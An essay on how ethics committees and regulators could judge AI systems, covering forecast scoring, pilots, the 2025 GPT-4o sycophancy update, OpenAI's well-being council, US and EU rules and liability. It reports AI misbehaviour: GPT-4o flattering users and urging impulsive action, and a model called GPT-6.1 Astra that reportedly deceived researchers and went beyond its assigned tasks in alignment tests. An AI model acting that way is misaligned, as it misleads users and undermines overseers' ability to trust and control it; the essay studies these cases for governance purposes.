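Research ethics committees have reviewed studies for decades, but as of 2023 nobody could say how much harm they had prevented in the US. That year, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the country's committees, known as institutional review boards. It found that the two federal agencies that oversee the boards had not evaluated how well they protect people, almost 50 years after the National Research Act. It recommended that the agencies work with experts on ways to measure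 this.

A research ethics board that makes researchers warn patients about a dangerous side effect has probably prevented some harm, even if nobody counts it. But people who want AI committees to copy these boards can't cite measured results as a reason.

AI makes ethics review harder. WHO argues that research ethics committees see projects too early. It adds that private companies may never submit their health AI research to a committee, and that separate committees may fail to coordinate when a study covers several countries. Each committee might then approve its own part without anyone examining the whole study.

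Experts also struggle to forecast the results of ordinary medical trials. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists how likely trials in their own field were to meet their main goal. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the trial succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

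The specialists averaged 0.29, which is worse than they would have scored by always answering 50%. They were roughly right about how many trials would succeed (34% on average, against an actual 40%), but they could hardly tell which ones. This was a hard test, because researchers usually run a trial only when experts don't know the answer. But experts often don't know how a new AI system will turn out either, and most members of an ethics committee know less about it than these doctors knew about cancer drugs. A committee would probably do better to ask how often similar systems have worked than to trust its impression of the new one.

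### The harm nobody sees

Even an agency that tried to measure a committee's success would face a selection problem. It can observe what happens after an approval, but a system that the committee refuses never gets the chance to hurt anyone. Suppose two committees each review 100 systems:

| | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems among the applications | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful systems refused | 15 | 0 |
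| Harmful systems launched | 5 | 5 |

Suppose Committee A stops 15 of the 20 harmful systems it reviews, while Committee B approves everything, including five harmful systems. The public sees five disasters from each. To tell the committees apart, someone would have to know how many of the systems Committee A refused would have done harm.

The same problem makes it hard to tell when a committee is too cautious. If Committee A also refused ten systems that would have saved lives, nobody could identify the people those systems would have saved. The benefits of a correct refusal are hard to measure too. West Midlands Police shelved its violence model partly because of its ethics committee. This was very probably right given the error in the code, but nobody can count the people whom officers would have wrongly treated as dangerous.

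Selection can also distort the record of systems that do launch. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient who then never develops sepsis, a simple count records a false alarm. In Allegheny, the tool predicts removals, but it also helps decide which families are investigated, and an investigation can lead to a removal. The ACLU's audit describes this as a feedback loop. A prediction could therefore come true partly because it influenced the decision to investigate.

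### What was missing before launch

Better technical work could have prevented some of these failures, most clearly that of the first sepsis model. Others came from not knowing how people would use the system. Neither Dare and Gambrill nor the developers could know how often supervisors would override a score of 19. In Bean's study, the models had the medical knowledge, but their test results didn't indicate what patients would leave out. Amsterdam's welfare program went through years of design and bias testing, but its pilot still produced a new gap between men and women.

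Replacing a committee's philosopher with an engineer, or the reverse, won't fix this, because neither can supply facts about users who haven't started using the system. A trial with real screeners or patients can provide some of those facts, but it also puts the system into use on a small scale, and the committee has to decide whether to allow that before it has the results.

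## Can a committee judge a general-purpose model whose uses are unknown?

The screening tool in Allegheny County and the sepsis alarm each had one use, so reviewers knew which families or patients to think about. People can use the same large language model to write a wedding speech, ask about chest pain, or look for weaknesses in a bank's software, and they choose most of these uses after the launch. Microsoft sold Copilot as an office assistant and presumably didn't expect it to be used in football policing.

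A committee reviewing such a model has much less to go on than the invented hospital's committee had:

| | Infection alarm | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn nurses about infections | Whatever each user asks for |
| Users | Nurses on known wards | Anyone with an account, and businesses that build products on the model |
| People affected | The hospital's patients | The users, and anyone they advise, write to or attack |
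| Safeguards | The hospital decides who answers the pager | The developer sets some, and each business adds or omits others later |
| Errors | Missed infections and false alarms | Different for every use |

Even a simple error rate is hard to interpret, because it depends on what people ask. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 1% of questions about programming and 10% of questions about health. If 5% of questions are about health and the rest are about programming, about 1.5% of all answers will be bad. If 30% are about health, the figure will be 3.7%, and the bad answers will do more damage. The developer can measure both rates before launch, but can only guess the mix of questions.

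### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that many people in AI wrongly treat safety as a property of the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think the mistaken assumption explains why companies spend so much on attacking their own models before release, and why policymakers look for an amount of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous.

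Suppose someone asks a model for a polite email telling staff to confirm their passwords through a link by Friday. The company's IT department and a thief could both use the same text. Whether it is harmful depends on who sends it and where the link goes, and the model may have no information about either. A spam filter that checks the link would do more good than training the model to refuse, which would deprive the IT department of a useful tool and delay the thief only by the five minutes it takes to write the email by hand.

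If this is right, a committee can't certify a model as safe from its test results, however good they are. It would have to examine the whole system in which the model is used, and most of the systems that will use a general-purpose model don't exist yet.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts much of this but objects to the sweeping conclusion. Some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and working out which belongs where takes skill.

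The reply seems right, because some abilities and tendencies are dangerous in almost any setting. An evaluator can give a model a practice computer network and see whether it breaks in without help. If it does, every product built on that model may have the same ability unless someone restricts it. An evaluator can also check whether the model lies about what it has done. A hospital, a bank and a school would all want to know that, even though none of them has told the developer how it plans to use the model.

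A committee can reasonably refuse a general-purpose model because of what it does in these tests, but it can't approve all of the model's uses just because the tests found nothing. A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, while one that fails might still succeed with better instructions, more time or another piece of software.

### The update that felt wrong

Some faults are harder to classify than breaking into a network. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

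OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains how the update passed review. The offline tests, which the company runs before any customer sees a model, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had used the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back for that reason alone, and it chose to launch.

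The launch review included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The user trials were also a poor way to find it. According to the newsletter Interconnects, they measured how long people spent with the model and whether they gave its answers a thumbs up or down. A flattering model would likely do well on both measures, so a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident, mistakenly, that the model was ready to launch.

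A small trial can also miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If an update led one in 100,000 of them to stop taking medicine they need, 5,000 people would be affected, but a trial with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of including none of them.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. But OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and that some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. If a manager had asked what harm this change would do, the testers might not have had a good answer.

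Interconnects expresses sympathy for the people who had to decide, because odd models are common during development, their faults are hard to identify, and OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of other signals to consider. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they are uneasy about ten good updates for every bad one, cancelling every update that worried them would waste a lot of useful work.

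However, OpenAI could have waited a week instead of immediately launching or cancelling the update, and used the time to collect the conversations that had bothered the testers and look for what they had in common. A week's delay does little harm compared with sending a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people, so testers are worth listening to even if they are wrong fairly often.

Someone from outside engineering might also have helped here. A psychologist or philosopher who heard that the tone had changed could have asked whether the model still disagreed with people when they were wrong. But they would have had to use the model or talk to somebody who had. An ethics committee that read only the test results would have seen good scores and probably approved the update.

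OpenAI says it will now treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, according to the technology reporter Carl Franzen. It also acknowledges that numbers alone aren't always the best way to judge a model. These are sensible changes, although the company's own managers still decide how much weight to give testers' unease.

The episode is a problem for anyone who has already approved a product built on such a model. If a school's committee had carefully reviewed ChatGPT in March 2025 and allowed pupils to use it, those pupils could have been talking to a noticeably different model by the last weekend of April, although the school had changed nothing.

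### The council on well-being

In October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of eight outside experts on well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes them as people who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. Gülen's *OpenAI establishes eight member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions* (2025) lists researchers from Boston Children's Hospital and Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic among them. The council's job is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI had already been consulting many of the members informally, for instance about parental controls.

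Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, CEO Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the announcement surprised OpenAI employees. The planned mode would at first have been limited to text.

All eight members opposed OpenAI's adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that people could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find ways to access the mode. One member pointed to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI reportedly kept working on the mode. Engadget and The Decoder both rely on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, so they don't independently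 confirm each other.

There is some evidence for the prediction about minors. At one point, OpenAI's age check misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and some of the minors it blocked would get in by borrowing a parent's account. The council had made the right kind of forecast, because it named a specific failure that engineers could then measure.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the mode was still coming. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems were also reasons for the delay. The council may have contributed to those concerns, but the failing age check could explain the delay just as well. Because the mode hadn't launched, nobody could yet check the prediction about dependence.

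The council had an easier task than a committee reviewing a whole model. It knew what people would use the mode for, roughly who would want it, and who had to be kept out, so its members could draw on what they knew about teenagers and lonely adults. The same eight people would have had much less to say if they had been asked to approve GPT-4o for every possible purpose.

Altman defended the plan by writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." He had a point, because a psychologist who can predict that some adults will become dependent on a chatbot has no special authority to decide whether adults may take that risk. But nobody elected OpenAI's executives either, and according to The Decoder, Altman had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. His argument doesn't apply to minors, whom the company itself wanted to keep out.

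### A launch that tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

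Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of those tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. These faults are more serious in a model left to work alone, because its user can't check each step.

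This case supports Cullen's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The evaluators didn't have to know whether customers would use GPT-6.1 Astra to book flights or manage a hospital's records, because customers doing either wouldn't want a model that deceives them. The tests gave OpenAI a good reason to stop, even though nobody could have listed the model's uses.

But OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and decided what counted as passing. It also followed the test results both times. It launched GPT-4o after good scores, even though testers were uneasy, and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after bad ones. So the second decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model with good scores because experienced users felt that something was wrong.

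As with any refused system, nobody can measure the harm this prevented. But the decision is fairly strong evidence that a company under commercial pressure can give up a planned launch because of what its evaluators found.

### Who would decide under the American proposals?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, require some form of evaluation, and let the government block dangerous models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published his own outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

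| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who could block it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, whose approval every advanced model would need before release | New Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator | New version of an earlier bill |
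| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | The government, which could also block risky training | Outline rather than a bill |

None of these is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. It would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally or sold them, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

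The Trump administration hasn't waited for Congress. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reports that in June 2026 the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

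Hashim and colleagues mention no seat for ethicists or members of the public in any of the three bills, although their short article could easily have left out an advisory panel. Amodei's main proposals are about risk assessments, testing and government powers. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" while writing it (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These could include ethicists, but advising on the bill would not in itself give them a say in whether a model is launched.

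The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given the public two smaller roles. The official in charge would have had to publish draft rules for public comment before making them final, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Members of the public could also have reported safety incidents in confidence, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Neither role would have let anyone outside the government vote on a particular model.

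That version also gave voters little control over who made the decisions. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the official without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* suggests that this was probably left over from an earlier draft that gave the post a different title. The omission mattered either way, because the official would have licensed the organisations that check frontier models.

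### The case for leaving it to technical evaluators

The bills mainly address disasters, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone attack a power grid. People who disagree about erotica or predictive policing can usually agree that these would be terrible. They need someone who can test the model to find out how likely such a disaster is.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already evaluates AI models, an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release. One of its reasons is that everyone understands a government agency that checks a product and either allows it or doesn't. A panel that also had to represent philosophers, religious groups and the public might spend its first year arguing about its members, and Google's council lasted only a week.

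The pace of releases is another reason. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, followed it with two more models, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A committee that met every three months, like the one in the West Midlands, would have had to review all four at one meeting or delay most of them.

Technical evaluators can fall behind as well. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed a deadline, so the strength of the check would depend on the agency's staffing and tools. The institute adds that because there are roughly five frontier companies, the government could probably do the tests faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

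### The case for including other people

As with the courts' risk scores, more testing can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose evaluators estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that it will speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives. The expected number of deaths from an attack is ten, so releasing the model would save a net 40 lives on average. Some people would release it on that basis. Others would say that a company may not impose even a small chance of mass murder on people who never agreed to it.

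A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 wrote such choices into its rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have had to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the companies could have paid them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

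Someone had to choose 50 people rather than five or 500, and no experiment could have settled the number. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates complained, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The advocates had no formal role and had an effect only because someone leaked the draft.

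The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably have passed under Anthropic's draft, and so would an erotic mode that made thousands of people unhappy and dependent, because neither harm comes from one of the three listed causes. That may be reasonable for a law about disasters, but approval under such a law would be very little evidence that a model is good for its users. Companies would still be tempted to advertise approval as proof that the model was safe.

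Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing obliges them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers what to choose.

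Disclosure would help, since nobody can object to a threshold they have never seen. But a company could disclose that it stopped testing after two weeks and launch anyway. It would be better for ethicists and members of the public to help set the thresholds and decide which behaviours evaluators must test for. They would have time to argue because the same rules would apply to many models. Inviting written comments is a weaker way to involve them, since a large developer can pay a team of lawyers to write comments and most of the public will never hear about the draft rules.

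Technical evaluators could then apply the thresholds to each new model without waiting for a committee to meet. Before a launch, the regulator could give a few outsiders a week with the model, including people who work with teenagers or the mentally ill, and require the developer to answer their concerns in writing. The outsiders wouldn't have to prove that something was wrong. OpenAI's testers were right that something was wrong in April 2025, but they couldn't have proved it.

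Even this arrangement wouldn't amount to approval of every use. A hospital that wants a chatbot to advise patients would still need its own review of the chatbot's actual instructions, its users and the staff involved. The developer should also have to tell the hospital before changing the model.

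## How could a committee be held to real-world results?

To be held to results, a committee has to say before the launch what it expects to happen, arrange for someone to measure what does happen, and publish the comparison. If it only calls a hospital alarm "acceptable with conditions," it has said almost nothing that later events could prove wrong. Even if nurses stop answering the pager, the committee can reply that it never said they would keep answering.

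### Predictions that can turn out wrong

The committee reviewing the invented infection alarm could start with a list like this one, for the first six months of use:

| Prediction | Probability | Who is likely to foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one in five pages is for a real infection | 25% | Statistician |
| By the eighth week, nurses leave more than a fifth of pages unanswered for 15 minutes | 60% | Nurse |
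| The alarm misses a larger share of infections in patients over 75 than in younger ones | 35% | Doctor or engineer |
| Infected patients on wards with the alarm get antibiotics at least half an hour sooner than those on wards without it | 50% | Doctor |

Members should write down their numerical predictions before they hear anyone else's, so that the nurse doesn't defer to the engineer on how nurses will act. The philosophers and the former patient can contribute more when the committee is choosing what to predict, since an engineer might not think of counting the patients whom staff wake at 3 a.m. for an unnecessary blood test. The statistician has to define each measure so that two people checking the same records would get the same answer. Otherwise the team could later count a doctor's suspicion as a "real infection". The lawyer has to get the hospital to promise in writing to provide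 the data.

The committee can then grade each prediction with the Brier score, on which the cancer specialists averaged so badly. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the nurses stop answering, a member who gave this a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the nurses keep answering, the same two members score 0.01 and 0.36.

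Members get the best (lowest) expected score by writing the probability they actually believe. If a member believes the chance is 30% but writes 10% to please the hospital, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Writing 30% would lower it to 0.21. In general, writing q when one believes p adds (q − p)² to the expected score.

One prediction proves very little, since a 10% event does happen one time in ten. Suppose a committee has predicted the chance of harm in 20 cases. It said 60% in five cases, and harm occurred in three of them. It said 10% in the other 15, and harm occurred in one. The average squared error of its predictions is about 0.11. Predicting the overall rate of 20% every time would have given an error of 0.16, so the committee could tell risky systems from safe ones to some extent. The developers should make the same predictions. If they do better than the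 committee year after year, the committee should listen to them more. If they are always too optimistic, the committee will know by how much.

The score is almost useless for testing forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and a member says it is zero, the mistake adds only 0.000001 to the expected score. A committee could therefore score very well on forecasts about pagers and antibiotics and still be very bad at judging whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

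### A small launch first

The infection alarm was to run silently for its first two months. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI that predicts sepsis after major abdominal surgery, recommends this kind of silent phase to find out whether data arrive in time, how many alerts the program would send, and how accurate it is on current patients. The hospital can also score several of the committee's predictions at this stage, even if the committee then rejects the alarm. But a silent alarm can't show whether nurses will respond to it, so the next step is to switch it on in a few wards.

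The hospital has to train its staff ward by ward anyway. If it draws lots for the order, the wards still waiting provide a fair comparison at little extra cost, and the team can't begin with the ward whose staff are keenest on the project. An engineer has to confirm that every ward is running the version the committee approved.

A statistician has to say what the pilot is big enough to show. Suppose 1% of patients die of infections and the alarm would cut this to 0.8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 35,000 patients with the alarm and 35,000 without it, and more if wards differ a lot. A much smaller pilot could measure how long it takes to give antibiotics, though that outcome is less important than death.

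Rare harms are harder still. If nobody among n users suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it comes from asking how high the rate p could be before a clean result became very unlikely. The chance that n people all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For a product that will reach 100 million people, it gives these limits at 95% confidence:

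| Users in the pilot, none seriously harmed | Highest plausible rate | People harmed among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

This is the argument for releasing a widely used product in increasingly large stages, with a pause between them to look at the results. The table is optimistic, because its limits hold only if later users resemble the early ones and somebody notices every harm. Teenagers and criminals may arrive only after the full launch, and if the company hears about only half of the harms, the limits double.

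### When to stop

The committee should set the stopping conditions before the hospital announces its new alarm, because a bad week is easy to explain away afterwards. Suppose it tells the hospital to switch the alarm off if fewer than ten of the first 50 pages are for a real infection. If 30% of pages are for real infections, as expected from the tests, the rule has a 4% chance of stopping a good alarm through bad luck. If that share has fallen to 14%, the rule will stop the alarm about 85% of the time.

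A statistician can work out these percentages, but the whole committee should choose between a stricter and a looser rule, because that means weighing needless treatment against missed infections. The committee also has to name someone who can switch the alarm off without calling a meeting, preferably a senior doctor who didn't help to build it. Andrews points out that monitoring is useless without skilled staff who can act on what it finds.

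The follow-up review needs somebody who didn't vote for the approval, as well as the nurses who have carried the pager. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye surgery, has a useful list of what to monitor after launch, including changes in patients and equipment, how often staff override the program, and how well it works for different groups. A single quick check may mislead because performance can change over time. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of hospital AI, cites a program for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUC moved between 0.66 and 0.74 during its first 19 weeks in use.

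The committee should then publish its original predictions, the results and the scores on a date it set when it approved the model. If it could choose the date later, it would be tempted to wait for better results.

### What the law already requires

According to Geopolitechs' translation, China's rules require follow-up reviews every 12 months, or every six for listed high-risk work. If the risks of listed work change significantly, the rules also require a new review and a new expert opinion. Organisations must file annual reports on their committee's work, as well as reports on the progress of listed projects. Those reports would be well suited to comparing forecasts with results, but the rules don't require this.

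The EU AI Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The company uses these data to judge whether the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements, not whether people are better off. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so it may be weakest for tools that predict crime.

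The other duty falls on certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies and private providers of public services. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires them to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. They must name the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if the harm occurs. This is close to a list of predictions without probabilities. But they have to update the assessment only if they judge that something in it has changed, and the article doesn't require them to check whether the harms they listed occurred.

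In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. The rights assessment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The monitoring duty kept its original date, but the requirements companies would check their systems against don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. As of December 2026, companies therefore have very little to check compliance with. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template instead of the binding one it was originally supposed to adopt.

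One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Older systems get a larger exemption. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program before the December 2027 date, it can keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that may work well, but it also gives a company that finds a flaw a reason not to change the design.

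The same regulation requires each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, where developers can test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. It also allows companies to test many high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market.

### Do committees look again?

Medical research has had such duties for much longer, and its record is poor. *Differences and structural weaknesses of institutional mechanisms for health research ethics* examined ethics committees in Burkina Faso, Palestine, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Committee chairs and members said they were obliged to monitor every study they approved. But none of the four committees had the resources to check whether participants were safe and treated with dignity, so they could only review files and approve them.

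*Quality problems of clinical trials in China*, a review of earlier research, lists ignored follow-up reviews among the failings of ethics committees there. That evidence covers medical trials and predates the AI rules. Those rules are too new to judge, since a project approved in April 2026 isn't due for its first ordinary follow-up until April 2027. In the West Midlands, no rule made the police bring a project back to the committee after launch, and some never returned.

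A committee that follows up on schedule may still rely on the applicant's own account. *Technical specifications for ethics review of human stem cell research* calls for a follow-up at least once a year, but the committee assesses the risks from progress reports that the researchers submit.

American hospitals do somewhat better with their own software. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored their models after launch. Accuracy checks rose from 62.6% of hospitals in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and bias checks rose from 45% to 56.9%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and one could count a single spreadsheet as monitoring. Still, a majority reported some monitoring, perhaps because hospitals already have patient records and staff who can analyse them, both of which most ethics committees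 lack.

Money and skill seem to be missing more often than rules. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, users and experts in five countries for *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025). It found that many people working with high-risk systems didn't know how to assess risks to rights systematically, and that their measures to reduce those risks were unproven. It concluded that self-assessment works only if independent bodies with enough staff and funding check it. A legislature that requires follow-up reviews without funding them will probably get more paperwork but not better oversight.

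### Delay, risk and missing data

Testing takes time, and some patients can't wait for the results. In the invented hospital's trial of 70,000 patients, if the alarm really prevents two deaths per 1,000 patients, about 70 people in the comparison group will die whom the alarm would have saved. A committee that insists on proof of fewer deaths may therefore be asking for too much. It could more reasonably accept good evidence that patients get treatment sooner, extend the alarm to every ward, and keep counting deaths afterwards.

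But the 70 deaths can be attributed to testing only if the alarm works. If it makes staff less watchful and causes two extra deaths per 1,000 patients, the comparison group is safer, and nobody knows before the pilot which group will do better. In an emergency, the committee may have to act on weaker evidence. China's measures allow for this through an emergency review that should normally take no more than 72 hours.

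People in a pilot also bear a risk for the benefit of those who come later. A patient can perhaps agree to that, but the welfare applicants in Amsterdam's pilot could hardly take their applications to another city. A committee can limit the risk by keeping the old procedure running alongside the new one, allowing only decisions that staff can reverse, and requiring the organisation to compensate anyone the pilot harms. If a wrong decision could put someone in prison or take away their child, the silent phase may be the only acceptable pilot.

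A hospital owns its patient records, so it can measure an alarm's effects even if the manufacturer would rather it didn't. With a chatbot, the company holds nearly all the evidence. The EU requires monitoring but leaves the company that sells the system to collect and analyze the data. A committee with binding power could refuse to approve a product unless an outside statistician gets the data directly. An advisory committee could only ask for this and, if the company refused, say so publicly.

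Some harms take years to appear. Doctors who rely on a diagnostic program may slowly lose the ability to diagnose patients without it, and a three-month pilot would miss this. A hospital could test a sample of its doctors without the program every year. This would cost little, but someone has to plan it before the skills are lost.

Other harms are hard to attribute. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to it for company. Offering a new feature to a random half of users for a year would help separate these explanations. It wouldn't help with a harm that spreads to everyone, such as a loss of trust in photographs, because people without the feature would suffer from it too. For a harm like this, a committee should say that it has no good way to check its prediction, rather than invent a measure that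 is easy to collect.

### Should liability replace approval?

If forecasts are so unreliable, a government could drop prior approval. Developers would launch when they liked, regulators would monitor the results, and anyone harmed could sue. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doesn't go that far, but argues that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 changes only postponed the problem.

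There is a good case for liability. Courts judge harm that has already happened, so they don't have to predict it. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no committee has thought of, and it knows its product better. Without a required review, useful products also reach people sooner, and small firms don't have to pay for reviews of harmless software.

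In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when the company understands the risks better than the regulator, and that it saves administrative costs because the courts get involved only after harm occurs. It works badly when the company couldn't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. People can't sue over errors they don't know about, such as a welfare applicant who never learns that a program flagged them or a patient who doesn't know that an alarm should have sounded.

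The problem of payment is worst for disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A $50 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but save the company $5 million. A company that cared only about its profits would skip it. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer would cover the whole amount.

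Compensation also can't undo every harm. The Robodebt settlement returned money to people the Australian government had wrongly pursued, but Andrews also notes reports of severe stress and allegations of suicides. Paying earlier wouldn't have reversed any deaths, though the prospect of having to pay might have made officials more careful.

So prior approval is worthwhile mainly where a harm would be irreversible, too large for the company to pay for, or hard for its victims to detect. A program that recommends films could launch without approval, and liability and monitoring could deal with any problems. The infection alarm falls in between, because a missed infection can kill, but the hospital can switch the alarm off within minutes of discovering a fault.

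A company can also withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For such a model, a staged release has to take place before the download becomes available, and even a trial in which a million users had no problems would provide little evidence of what one determined attacker could do. Because the committee can't wait for outcomes here, it has to rely on evaluators who try to make the model do harm, and it has to record in advance which results would lead it to refuse approval.
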